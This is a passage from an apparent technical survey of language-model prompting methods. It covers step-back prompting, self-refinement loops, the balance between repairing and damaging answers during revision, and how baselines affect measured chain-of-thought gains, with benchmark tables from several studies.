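| SituatedQA | 54.3 | 56.4 | 59.3 | 61.0 | 5.0 | 1.7 |
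| MuSiQue | 35.5 | 38.7 | 39.6 | 42.8 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| StrategyQA | 82.8 | 83.6 | 84.2 | 86.4 | 1.4 | 2.2 |

Retrieval alone therefore produced more than half of the TimeQA gain. Step-back helped most on the hard questions, where searching with the original wording did little good. Chain-of-thought did not help on TimeQA, which makes sense because reasoning can't supply a missing fact.

Even the 11.3-point gain may come partly from extra text rather than abstraction, because the step-back prompt contained two passages and the ordinary retrieval prompt contained the results of only one search. A fairer comparison would give ordinary retrieval a second search, using a rewording of the original question.

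Zheng and colleagues also report a step-back score of 66.0 percent on TimeQA without ordinary retrieval, but don't specify whether the model still received the passage found with the broader question. If it did, searching with the broader question instead of the original one raised the score by 8.6 points. If it did not, the broader question helped the model recall facts from its training, which raised the score by 24.5 points without any documents. A developer with no document collection would need to know which explanation is right.

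The 7-point gain on MuSiQue is also complicated by the worked example, whose "step-back question" is closer to decomposition than to abstraction. The original question asks when the studio that distributed *The Game* closed, and the step-back question asks which studio distributed *The Game*, which is the first half of the original. Adding step-back to retrieval on MuSiQue gained 3.2 points, only slightly more than the standard deviation of 2 to 3 points between runs.

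### Where the errors came from

The first stage was easy. Zheng and colleagues varied the number of worked examples on physics and TimeQA and found that one was enough. They also sorted every wrong physics answer by cause, and fewer than 10 percent involved a wrong or incomplete principle. In the rest, the model went wrong after that stage, mostly in its reasoning or arithmetic.

One of the few bad principles came up in a problem about two spheres with charges of +5e and −6e, where e is the size of the charge on an electron or proton. The spheres touch, and the model must choose which charges they could have afterwards. It named conservation of charge, which requires the total to stay at −1e, but left out the rule that charge comes in whole multiples of e. It therefore accepted +1.5e and −2.5e as possible.

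More often, the model had the right formula and misused it. In one problem, an astronaut who weighs 800 newtons on Earth lands on a planet with twice Earth's mass and twice its radius. Surface gravity is proportional to mass divided by radius squared, so it is 2/2² = 1/2 of Earth's, and the astronaut weighs 400 newtons. PaLM-2L wrote the correct formula but did not square the radius factor of 2, so it answered 800. A calculator or a second sample might have prevented this error, but a better principle could not have.

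Step-back also made some right answers wrong. Of the 151 physics questions, it corrected 31 (20.5 percent) and broke 18 (11.9 percent). The overall gain doesn't show these new errors, which matter if users already depend on the answers that the plain prompt gets right.

On TimeQA, the broader question rarely caused the remaining errors. In about 45 percent of them, the search found nothing useful, and in more than half, the model misread or misapplied a relevant passage. Compared with ordinary retrieval, step-back corrected 21.6 percent of answers and introduced errors in 6.3 percent. These figures are only rough, since they imply a larger gain than the 11.3 points in the accuracy results. On both benchmarks, a developer will probably gain more by improving the search or checking the reasoning than by refining the first prompt.

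### Setting it up, and when to leave it out

A developer can combine the two stages in one prompt by asking the model to state the principles and then apply them, as Zheng and colleagues did for GSM8K. This avoids sending the problem twice and waiting for a second response. Separate calls are necessary if the program has to search with the broader question before the model answers. They also let the developer log the principles and see which stage is failing. At Claude Opus 5.5's prices, a 100-token principle for a 100-token problem adds about 0.3 cents per question, mostly for writing the principle.

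One worked example in the first prompt is a reasonable starting point, and it should come from the same kind of task. For factual questions, Zheng and colleagues took theirs from each benchmark's training data, which excludes the test questions. A developer would have to write an example or pick one from past questions. Retrieval makes sense for questions about particular people, places and events, but Zheng and colleagues left it out for science problems, where the difficulty lies in the reasoning.

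For some questions, asking for the underlying principle first only adds an unnecessary model call. Asking who was president of the United States in 2000 is a plain lookup, and asking for the speed of light is already a question about a basic principle. A prompt can include an example that shows the model to leave such questions unchanged, as one of the StrategyQA examples does by repeating the original question.

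A principle can also be correct but useless. For a question about which sign shows that a chemical reaction is spontaneous, PaLM-2L's "principle" was just the definition of a spontaneous reaction. The model then reached the right answer using Gibbs free energy, which the first stage had not mentioned. In another published success, the original question asked which channel shows Thursday Night Football, and the step-back question was almost the same. Something in the procedure other than the abstraction improved these answers. A developer can check for this by reading a few dozen first-stage outputs and counting how many contain anything the final answer uses.

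### Independent tests

Step-back prompting has had few independent tests. Four from 2025 include it, but none repeats its combination with document retrieval, which produced the largest gain in the original tests.

*Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and *PMPO* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-14B, an openly available model with 14 billion parameters. Both papers introduce methods for improving prompts automatically and use step-back as one of the baselines to beat, so the researchers had little reason to tune it.

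| Test | Model | Plain prompt (%) | Step-back (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, hardest subset | GPT-4o-mini | 38.9 | 42.4 |
| AGIEval-MATH, hardest problems | GPT-4o-mini | 42.1 | 47.5 |
| LIAR: is a political statement false? | GPT-4o-mini | 63.5 | 62.8 |
| WSC: what does a pronoun refer to? | GPT-4o-mini | 72.4 | 78.7 |
| Navigate: do the directions lead back to the start? | GPT-4o-mini | 91.3 | 93.5 |
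| BIG-Bench Hard, 23 reasoning tasks | Qwen2.5-14B | 59.3 | 77.3 |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-14B | 87.1 | 92.5 |
| AQuA | Qwen2.5-14B | 76.0 | 81.1 |

Step-back prompting scored 18 points higher than Zhao and colleagues' plain prompt on BIG-Bench Hard, but the plain prompt allowed only an answer, and ordinary chain-of-thought got within about 2 points of step-back. On one of the tasks, arithmetic with several operations, the score rose from 5 to 96 percent, as we would expect from any prompt that lets the model write its working. The gains for GPT-4o-mini, mostly 2 to 6 points, are probably closer to what a developer would see.

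Kusano, Akimoto and Takeoka (2025), in *Revisiting Prompt Engineering*, applied step-back prompting to product recommendation. The model read a user's history and ranked ten items, one of which the user had chosen. The score was 1 if that item came first, 0.63 if it came second, 0.5 if it came third and 0 otherwise. The step-back prompt had no worked examples and asked the model to consider the principles and theories behind the question before ranking. Average scores rose from 0.458 to 0.476 with GPT-4.1-mini, from 0.439 to 0.481 with Llama 3.3 70B and from 0.432 to 0.460 with GPT-4o-mini.

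The score of Amazon's Nova Lite, a weaker model, fell from 0.389 to 0.348. With step-back, it failed to return a ranking 39.6 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent with the plain prompt, and Kusano and colleagues substituted a random order for each failure. They attribute many of these failures to conversations that grew too long for the model to process. The drop therefore reflects the extra text that step-back generates and is weak evidence about the quality of the principles. The score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model in the comparison, rose only from 0.621 to 0.628, while the cost more than doubled.

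The least favorable results come from software engineering. Santana Junior, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Prompting Technique Should I Use?*, compared 14 prompting techniques on ten tasks, such as finding defects and translating code, with four models. Step-back was never the best technique for any task with any model. With o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, it was the worst of the 14 on code-understanding tasks overall. Showing the model similar solved examples worked best on many of the tasks. Never ranking first is weak evidence against step-back, because a technique that came second or third out of 14 would still be useful, but its last place with o3-mini is a better reason for caution.

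### Training a model to write the abstraction

All of these tests rely on the model's existing ability to write a useful principle. In *RLAD*, Qu, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained one model to write abstractions and another to use them. These abstractions are more specific than a law of physics, since each is a hint for the problem at hand, such as a technique, an intermediate result or a warning about a common mistake.

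In one of their problems, the task is to find the probability that a random subset of the divisors of 2025 has a least common multiple of 2025. The hint is to describe each divisor by its prime exponents. Since 2025 = 3⁴ × 5², there are 5 × 3 = 15 divisors, and the subset needs at least one multiple of 3⁴ and at least one multiple of 5². Three divisors are multiples of 3⁴, five are multiples of 5², and one is both. So 2¹⁵ − 2¹² − 2¹⁰ + 2⁸ = 27,904 of the 32,768 subsets qualify, a probability of 109/128. The hint contains none of these numbers, but it reduces an unfamiliar problem to routine counting.

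Before any training, Qu and colleagues tested hints from several models on school word problems and found that most didn't help. Only long, detailed hints from o4-mini, another OpenAI reasoning model, improved results consistently, and only when the model solving the problem was good enough to follow them. This suggests that a weak model asked to state a principle in a few words may not benefit from its own answer.

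Training began with o4-mini summarizing several attempts at each problem into hints. Qu and colleagues discarded hints that gave away the answer or didn't raise a solver's success rate, and trained a hint writer on the rest. They then trained the hint writer and a solver with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. The hint writer's reward was the share of solutions that were correct with its hint. The solver, which started as the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, earned a reward for correct answers only when it had a hint, so that it would learn to use hints.

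On the AIME 2025 mathematics benchmark, the trained solver scored 38.0 percent without hints and 42.5 percent with them. The same model scored 37.9 percent after ordinary reinforcement learning. The paper's summary reports an average improvement of 44 percent over ordinary training, but the relative improvement in these scores is 12 percent. Choosing the best of four hints for each problem raises the score to 48.3 percent, though a developer couldn't do that without knowing the answers. On two other mathematics benchmarks, hints added only 1.3 and 1.1 points to the trained solver's score.

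Solvers that had not learned to use hints often did worse with them. Qu and colleagues gave hints to the original Qwen3 and to the version with ordinary reinforcement learning. They tested each on three benchmarks, and accuracy fell in three of the six cases. The original model dropped from 86.4 to 78.0 percent on AMC 2023, an easier competition. But o4-mini, a stronger solver, improved from 80.4 to 85.8 percent with hints from the small trained model, even without special training. The model that writes the abstraction therefore need not be as capable as the one that uses it.

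## Self-refinement: critique and revision by the same model

Most of the physics errors that remained after step-back prompting were mistakes in the working, such as an unsquared radius. In self-refinement, the model reviews its finished answer and can correct such mistakes. This helps only if the model can identify which answers need changing, and much of the research since 2023 has tested whether it can.

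### How the loop works

For each task, Madaan and colleagues wrote separate prompts for drafting, feedback and revision, each with worked examples. The model writes a draft, then alternates between feedback and revision until the feedback contains a stopping signal or the loop reaches its limit. Only the revision prompt includes the history of earlier drafts and feedback.

The developer has to build a stopping signal into the feedback prompt, for example by asking for a score or a fixed phrase, because otherwise the loop always runs to its limit.

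In one example, the task is to make a program faster. The model's draft adds the numbers from 1 to n one at a time. The model then notes that this is slow and suggests the formula n(n + 1)/2. The revised program uses the formula, so it needs only three operations however large n is.

Madaan and colleagues asked for feedback like this, which identifies a specific fault and proposes a fix, and tested how much the detail matters. ChatGPT sped up 27.5 percent of programs with specific feedback, 26.0 percent with generic advice such as "Improve the efficiency of the code", and 24.8 percent with no feedback. The difference was much larger when ChatGPT rewrote reviews to express the opposite opinion. It scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none.

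The first round of critique and revision usually helped most. When the task was to speed up programs, it produced 5.0 of the 6.8 points gained over three rounds, averaged across three models. The newest version isn't always the best, because one quality can improve while another gets worse. This happened when the model invented acronyms, so Madaan and colleagues had it score several qualities of each output and used the scores to choose one.

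### Large gains in writing, almost none in mathematics

Madaan and colleagues tested the loop on seven tasks. These are the results for GPT-4:

| Task | Measure | Draft | After refinement | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply in a conversation | Preference | 25.4 | 74.6 | 49.2 |
| Reverse the opinion in a review | Preference | 3.8 | 36.2 | 32.4 |
| Invent an acronym | Preference | 30.4 | 56.0 | 25.6 |
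| Use 20 to 30 given concepts in a text | Concepts covered | 15.0 | 45.0 | 30.0 |
| Make code readable | Well-named variables | 27.4 | 56.2 | 28.8 |
| Make code faster | Programs improved | 27.3 | 36.0 | 8.7 |
| Solve GSM8K problems | Right answers | 92.9 | 93.1 | 0.2 |

For the preference scores, a judge, often GPT-4 itself, chose between the draft and the refined version, so the scores do not measure accuracy. The two conversation scores add up to 100, so the gain of 49.2 points means the judge chose the refined reply about three times out of four. Madaan and colleagues also ran blind comparisons with people and reported that GPT-4's preferences correlated with the human ones at 68 to 82 percent, depending on the task.

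GPT-4 had little room to improve on GSM8K, but the loop did no better with weaker models. GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1 percent and ChatGPT rose from 74.8 to 75.0. The problem was the feedback, which for ChatGPT was "everything looks good" on 94 percent of the solutions, although a quarter of the solutions were wrong. A mathematical error may be confined to a single line of an otherwise convincing solution. When an outside source identified the wrong answers for the model, the gain rose to more than 5 points.

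Self-refinement is easier on writing tasks than on problems with a single numerical answer, where changing a correct answer can only make it worse. The model can make almost any draft reply friendlier or more informative without first finding an error.

Madaan and colleagues also examined 35 cases in which refinement had failed to improve a math solution or a program's speed. The feedback put the error in the wrong place in 33 percent of these cases and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61 percent. The model applied good feedback incorrectly in only 6 percent. Vicuna-13B, a weaker, early open chat model, often could not produce feedback in the required format, and it repeated its draft even when the researchers supplied the feedback.

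### What happens without the answer key

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that several reported successes had relied on outside help. In earlier experiments, including those with Reflexion, a related method for agents, the program checked each answer against the answer key and ended the loop as soon as the model was right, so the model could never change a correct answer to a wrong one.

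Huang and colleagues ran the loop with and without this check. The model answered, then reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model and test | First answer | After the loop, with answer key | After the loop, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
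| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Every score rose with the answer key and fell without it. Some of the drops amount to only a few questions, such as four on CommonsenseQA, because GPT-4 answered only 200 questions on each of the first two tests and 100 on HotpotQA. The weaker Llama-2-70B fell much further on GSM8K, from 62.0 to 36.5 percent.

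The gain with the answer key could be achieved without any reasoning. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so four remain after a wrong answer, and up to two random guesses among them will find the right one half the time. That would raise GPT-3.5 from 75.8 to 87.9 percent, close to the 89.7 percent it reached by reviewing its answers.

Two of GPT-3.5's solutions show that self-review can help or mislead. In one problem, Christina needs 0.75 gift bags for each of 16 invited guests because a quarter of them won't come, and each bag costs $2. The model first subtracted the four absent guests and then also multiplied by 0.75, which gave 9 bags and $18. On review, it identified the double-counting and corrected the total to 12 bags and $24. In the other problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day, and four yogurts cost $5. The model correctly calculated a 30-day cost of $75, but when the program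 asked it to find problems with the answer, it reported a mistake that did not exist.

That request implies that the answer contains an error, so Huang and colleagues also tried more neutral ones. The best for GPT-4-Turbo was "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation." With that prompt, the model's accuracy on GSM8K went from 91.5 percent before review to 91.0 percent after, a difference of one question. Neutral wording can therefore prevent most of the damage, but it didn't improve accuracy.

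One of the large gains in writing also depended on the prompts. In the task with 20 to 30 concepts, Madaan and colleagues' drafting prompt did not clearly require the model to use every concept, but their feedback prompt asked it to look for missing ones. Huang and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-3.5 and found that refinement with the original prompts raised concept coverage from 53.0 to 61.1 percent. When they told the model in the drafting prompt to use every concept, the first draft scored 81.8 percent and refinement lowered it to 75.1. A developer should therefore move any fixed requirement from the feedback prompt to the drafting prompt before adding a refinement loop.

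### The arithmetic of repair and damage

These results follow a simple pattern. Let a be the share of answers that are right before a round, r the share of wrong answers that the round repairs, and b the share of right answers that it damages. The new accuracy is

a(1 − b) + (1 − a)r.

Suppose that the loop repairs 10 percent of wrong answers (r = 0.10) and damages 5 percent of right ones (b = 0.05). On 100 questions, a model that starts at 60 percent accuracy damages 3 of its 60 right answers on average and repairs 4 of its 40 wrong ones, so it ends at 61 percent. A model that starts at 90 percent damages 4.5 right answers and repairs only 1 wrong one, so it falls to 86.5 percent. The second model gets worse even though r is twice b, because it has nine times as many right answers to damage as wrong ones to repair.

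Accuracy stops changing when repairs and damage balance, which happens at r/(r + b). With these rates, that is 66.7 percent. If the rates stay the same, every model moves toward this figure:

| Starting accuracy (%) | After one round | After five rounds | Long-run limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 44.0 | 54.8 | 66.7 |
| 60 | 61.0 | 63.7 | 66.7 |
| 90 | 86.5 | 77.0 | 66.7 |

So the same loop can help a weak model and hurt a strong one. In practice a strong model may also have a higher ratio of r to b, but the ratio required rises with accuracy. At 90 percent accuracy, r has to be more than nine times b for the loop to help, and at 95 percent more than nineteen times.

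In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) measured how often a range of openly available models repaired wrong answers and damaged right ones. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, Llama-3.1-70B repaired 35.0 percent of its wrong answers and damaged 5.4 percent of its right ones. At those rates, revision would leave accuracy unchanged for a model that started at 87 percent. Llama-3.1-70B started at 89 percent and lost about a point. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B also repaired 35.0 percent of its wrong answers but damaged 19.1 percent of its right ones. It still gained 25.5 points because it started at only 17.4 percent. That starting score is far below what the model normally gets on GSM8K, so many of the repairs may have fixed unreadable or unfinished answers.

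### When the rates do not stay constant

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, turned this arithmetic into a theory of repeated self-correction. They call 1 − b the model's confidence level and r its critique score. If L is the limit r/(r + b), accuracy after t rounds is

L + (1 − r − b)ᵗ × (starting accuracy − L).

A developer can estimate r and b from one round and use the formula to predict the rest. Yang, Zhang and colleagues did this with eight models and eight benchmarks, though not every combination, and their predictions closely matched the results of five actual rounds. They also forced Llama3-8B to start from accuracies between 0 and 100 percent, and it moved toward the same final accuracy each time. When they prompted it with "Are you sure?", its accuracy on GSM8K fell toward a limit below its starting point.

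With a perfect check, the program stops whenever the answer is right, so b is zero and the theory predicts a limit of 100 percent. A programming task with a thorough test suite comes close to this, because the program can keep any version that passes.

The prediction assumes that r and b stay the same from round to round, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues checked only for Llama3-8B. One reason to expect r to fall is that the model repairs easier questions first. Suppose a model has 40 wrong answers out of 100 and never damages a right one. It has a 0.2 probability of repairing each of 20 wrong answers in each round, and can't repair the other 20 at all. The average repair rate is 0.10 in the first round, so the formula predicts that accuracy will eventually reach 100 percent. But the rate drops to 0.089 in the second round and keeps falling, and accuracy never passes 80 percent because 20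 answers can't be repaired.

The rates can also change because the model's input changes. Yang, Zhang and colleagues showed the model only its latest answer, which helps keep the rates stable, while Madaan and colleagues included the whole history. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, object that the theory cannot describe a loop that first helps and then hurts, since its curve moves toward the limit in only one direction. In their demonstration, accuracy rose from 45 to 87 percent in two rounds and then fell to 12 percent by the sixth. They caused the fall by switching to an unsuitable repair prompt in the third round, so the demonstration shows that such a curve is possible but does not measure how often one occurs in ordinary use.

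### RefineBench: finding the fault and fixing it

Most of this evidence concerns short answers to mathematics or multiple-choice questions. People also ask chatbots to improve essays and analyses, often without specifying what is wrong. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) covers both kinds of task with 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including essay questions from South Korean universities, law questions from the California bar exam, and difficult mathematics. Mathematics makes up 32 percent of the problems, the humanities and social sciences 19 percent, and law 14 percent.

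Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions about the answer. Some checklists came from the institutions that set the problems. For most of the others, language models wrote checklists from reference answers and the researchers revised them. Six specialists with doctorates then reviewed 854 checklist items and judged 96.1 percent of them appropriate. GPT-4.1 grades each answer, which passes only if it satisfies every item.

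Lee and colleagues tested 34 models over five turns (a first answer and up to four revisions). In the unguided version, the model decided what to change and when to stop. In the guided version, the program gave it a list of the checklist items its last answer had failed. The table gives the percentage of passing answers for some of the models.

| Model | First answer | Fifth turn, unguided | Fifth turn, guided |
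|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4 | 21.8 | 95.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.9 | 25.5 | 88.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |

Without guidance, Gemini 2.5 Flash gained the most of any model, at 2.6 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points, and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1 before rounding. With guidance, Claude Opus 4.1 went from 18.7 to 98.4 percent, and most large models passed or came near 90 percent. Llama 3.1 8B improved much less, so a small model may struggle even when told what to fix.

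To separate finding faults from fixing them, Lee and colleagues gave two models the complete checklist during otherwise unguided refinement. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8 percent, and Llama 3.1 70B rose from 4.6 to 48.2 percent. When models received only half of the checklist feedback, they fixed most of the items it covered and made little progress on the rest. Evidently, the models could make many of the changes but failed to identify which ones were needed.

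That result is partly due to the design of the test. A writer who hasn't seen the grading criteria can't be sure that an essay needs a particular argument, however carefully they reread it. Checklist items drawn from a reference answer may also reveal part of that answer, which would make guided refinement easier than acting on a typical user's complaint. As in the test with 20 to 30 concepts, a developer who knows the criteria should give them to the model from the start.

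Without guidance, self-refinement raised Claude Opus 4.1's score in law by 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 5.0, but both models improved little in mathematics and statistics. GPT-5 showed the opposite pattern. Letting Gemini 2.5 Pro reason for longer raised its scores at every turn but barely changed how much it gained from refinement.

DeepSeek-R1 is also a natural example of changing rates. Lee and colleagues tracked its results between turns, apparently by individual checklist item. In the first revision, it broke 6 percent of the items it had satisfied and fixed 3 percent of those it had failed. In the second, these rates rose to 43 and 14 percent. Applying the first revision's rates to the second would give 43 percent of items satisfied, but the model satisfied only 33 percent. After its first answer, it also used about 70 percent fewer reasoning tokens and checked its own work much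 less.

### Which revisions to accept

If a loop repairs some answers and damages others, the program could keep only some of the revisions. Zhang compared three policies in 82 combinations of model and test: keeping the first answer, always using the revision, and using a "gate", a small trained classifier that decides from the first answer whether to revise it. Always revising lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations. The gate had mixed results, as these examples show (accuracy in percent). In Corr2Cause, the model must judge whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim.

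| Model and test | Keep first answer | Always revise | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8 | 72.3 | 86.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4 | 43.0 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1 | 83.7 | 56.1 |

With Qwen2.5-7B, the gate selected many of the answers worth revising and skipped most of the others. With Llama-3.1-8B, almost all the improvement came from revision itself. With Qwen3-Coder, the gate blocked revisions that would have raised accuracy by nearly 28 points. Evaluations of a gate should therefore compare it with always revising as well as with never revising. Zhang treats the gate's results as exploratory because the surviving records do not always confirm that tuning and testing used separate questions.

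The wording of the revision request also matters. Zhang gave 11 models the same first answers to BoolQ questions and varied only the instruction. All five instructions lowered average accuracy. The least harmful instruction was to check the answer quickly and keep it unless the passage clearly contradicted it. Instructions that pushed the model to switch answers lowered accuracy the most.

A developer can get most of the benefit of this research by running one round of revision on a few hundred questions with known answers, then counting how many wrong answers it corrects and how many right answers it makes wrong. If the second number is larger, the developer is better off without the revision loop.

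### When to stop

Wu and colleagues add a checker to this calculation. The checker, usually a language model, votes on whether the current answer is right, but it sometimes accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones. The program uses the votes to update its estimate of the probability that the answer is right, and revises the answer only if that probability is below r/(r + b), the same balance point as before.

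At the earlier rates, revision breaks even when an answer has a 66.7 percent chance of being right. If a checker accepts 80 percent of right answers and 40 percent of wrong ones, and the model is right 60 percent of the time, an accepted answer has a 75 percent chance of being right, so the program should keep it. A rejected answer has a 33 percent chance, so the program should revise it. If the model is right 90 percent of the time, even a rejected answer has a 75 percent chance of being right. The program should keep it, because the checker is too unreliable and the repair too risky to justify a change.

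Wu and colleagues tested the stopping rule with eight votes per round and up to 300 labeled examples for estimating the rates. Their headline result, a 60.6-point advantage over a loop that always runs for five rounds, comes from a stress test on GSM8K with deliberately mismatched repair prompts. In that test, Qwen2.5-3B scored 70.0 percent without repair, 11.6 percent after five rounds and 72.2 percent with the stopping rule. The comparison with no repair is more useful, and that 2.2-point gain could be due to chance. With suitable prompts, the same model rose from 74.0 to 87.5 percent after five rounds but reached only 84.5 percent with the stopping rule.

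The rule also needs a checker that can tell right answers from wrong ones. When Llama-3-8B was the checker, it accepted right answers hardly more often than wrong ones, and the rule scored only 22.3 percent, compared with 80.3 percent for doing nothing. For such cases, Wu and colleagues propose a fallback that replaces the best answer so far only if a new one beats it by at least five of the eight votes. This fallback scored 79.3 percent.

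### Why exact feedback still falls short

External feedback makes a successful revision more likely because it identifies which answers are wrong, but the model still has to use it to correct them. In *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), models had up to ten attempts at each question. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini received the correct answer, along with a full solution where one existed, and explained the error. A filter hid the final answer if the explanation revealed it. Accuracy could not fall between attempts because the program stopped after a correct answer.

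When given detailed explanations as feedback, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3 percent on AIME 2024, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that it was wrong. But all the models tested, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, stopped improving before they reached the accuracy they would have had by using all the feedback. Even the best models fell short of that accuracy by 15 to 25 points on AIME and 3 to 8 points on GPQA. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four attempts.

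Unclear feedback explains some of these failures, but Jiang, Zhang and colleagues attribute most of them to models not following clear, correct feedback. On MMLU's four-option questions, a model that never repeated a rejected option would need at most four attempts, yet models often repeated the same one or two. Raising the temperature and telling the model to avoid its earlier wrong answers reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. The researchers found no link between the failures and the model's confidence or its familiarity with the subject.

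*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removed doubt about the quality of the feedback by giving 19 models writing tasks that a program can check exactly, such as producing a paragraph with a set number of words. After each draft, the program listed every remaining violation, for up to eight revisions. Average success over three kinds of task ranged from 17.4 percent for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 99.0 percent, so this sort of feedback is nearly always enough for the best current models.

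Neither model size nor the quality of the first draft alone explains why some models revise to a target length better than others. Llama 3.1 8B met 79.4 percent of the length targets, while the larger Qwen3 32B met only 30.0 percent. Starting from identical drafts, Llama succeeded 42.5 to 77.1 percentage points more often than three other models of similar size. Some models misjudged the size of the edit. When Qwen3 30B-A3B received requests ranging from cutting 10 words to adding 20, its typical revision left the length unchanged. Failed runs also tended to return to earlier drafts, and runs were less likely to succeed after repeating a draft. A program can detect an identical draft and stop the loop or send the task to another model.

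### Refining several answers before a vote

Most studies that report gains from unaided refinement in mathematics combine it with sampling. In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) had a model write eight independent solutions and put each through four rounds of rewriting, criticism and correction. The program then took a majority vote on the final answers. A revision can make a right answer wrong, but the vote still gives the right answer as long as enough of the other solutions stay right.

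Across four small open models and five mathematics benchmarks, refinement did better than an ordinary vote over eight solutions in 18 of 20 comparisons, tied in one and lost in one. On MATH-500, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 49.8 to 56.2 percent and Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 79.0 to 81.6. The gains on the two AIME tests amount to one to three problems each.

Qwen2.5-1.5B gained the most, rising from 29.4 to 58.0 percent on MATH-500. When Bilal and colleagues had the model correct its solution without a critique, it still scored 55.6 percent. Rewriting therefore accounted for nearly all of the improvement, perhaps because a weak model's first solutions are often incomplete.

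Developers have also used refinement loops with much stronger models on olympiad mathematics, but this version needs a lot of computation even with small models. Each of the eight solutions takes one call to write and twelve to refine, so the method uses 104 calls per question, compared with eight for the ordinary vote. Bilal and colleagues report the extra computation but did not test the ordinary vote with an equal amount, so more samples might have closed some of the gap.

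## Measuring what a prompt adds

The gain from a prompt is accuracy with the prompt minus accuracy in a baseline. Both numbers depend on factors unrelated to how well the model reasons, such as how the developer asks for a direct answer, how the program grades answers and which questions are in the test. Any of these can create or hide a gain of several points.

### Asking for a direct answer and forcing one

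To measure what chain-of-thought adds, a developer has to know how the model performs without it. Many models write out their working even when asked for only the final answer, and switching off a model's reasoning mode does not reliably prevent this. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with its reasoning mode off, still reasoned visibly in 99.9 percent of its answers to open-ended mathematics questions. A baseline made up of such answers already includes much of the reasoning whose effect the developer is trying to measure.

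Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, used two baselines to measure how much it matters whether a model reasons in its direct answers. In the requested baseline, the evaluator asks for the answer without any working. In the forced baseline, the evaluator writes the opening of the model's answer and cuts the model off after at most 16 more tokens, which is enough for a number but not for a calculation. They also checked 20 published comparisons and found that 16 did nothing to stop the model from reasoning in its direct answers.

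They ran both baselines and a chain-of-thought prompt on 29 open-weight models with up to 35 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K, MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of logic and language tasks. On one MATH-500 problem, which asks for 10 divided by 2/3, a Qwen3 model wrote 218 tokens with chain-of-thought, 84 when asked for only the answer and 12 when forced to give only the answer.

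The share of a model's requested answers that run past 16 tokens is called w. It averaged 43 percent on both GSM8K and MATH-500 and 32 percent on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, individual models ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Computing w requires no answer key because it only involves counting tokens.

The length of an answer is a rough sign of whether it contains reasoning. Ariel and colleagues had a language model read 2,525 requested answers and check each one for a step that the question did not already state. At most 1 percent of the short answers contained one, compared with 68 percent of the long answers on MATH-500, 63 percent on GSM8K and 44 percent on BIG-Bench Hard. Most of the other long answers only added text, such as a restatement of the question.

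Long requested answers were also much more accurate than forced ones. On MATH-500, 38.0 percent of the long answers were correct. On the same questions, the same models scored 17.7 percent when forced and 46.9 percent with chain-of-thought. Short requested answers were about as accurate as forced ones (24.3 percent against 27.9).

### Correcting for unrequested reasoning

The choice of baseline made a large difference for Qwen4-Max, a commercial model that Ariel and colleagues ran with its reasoning mode off. On the 398 MATH-500 questions with numerical answers, chain-of-thought gained 2.7 points over the requested baseline (95 percent interval 1.5 to 3.9) and 16.0 points over the forced one (12.5 to 19.5).

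Qwen4-Max gave long answers to 79 percent of these questions when asked for the answer alone. If those answers were already as good as chain-of-thought, the prompt could only help on the other 21 percent. The expected gain over the requested baseline is therefore

16.0 × (1 − 0.79) ≈ 3.4 points,

which is close to the 2.7 that Ariel and colleagues measured. On BIG-Bench Hard, where w was 39 percent, the same correction turns a forced-baseline gain of 16.2 points into 9.9, against a measured 8.0.

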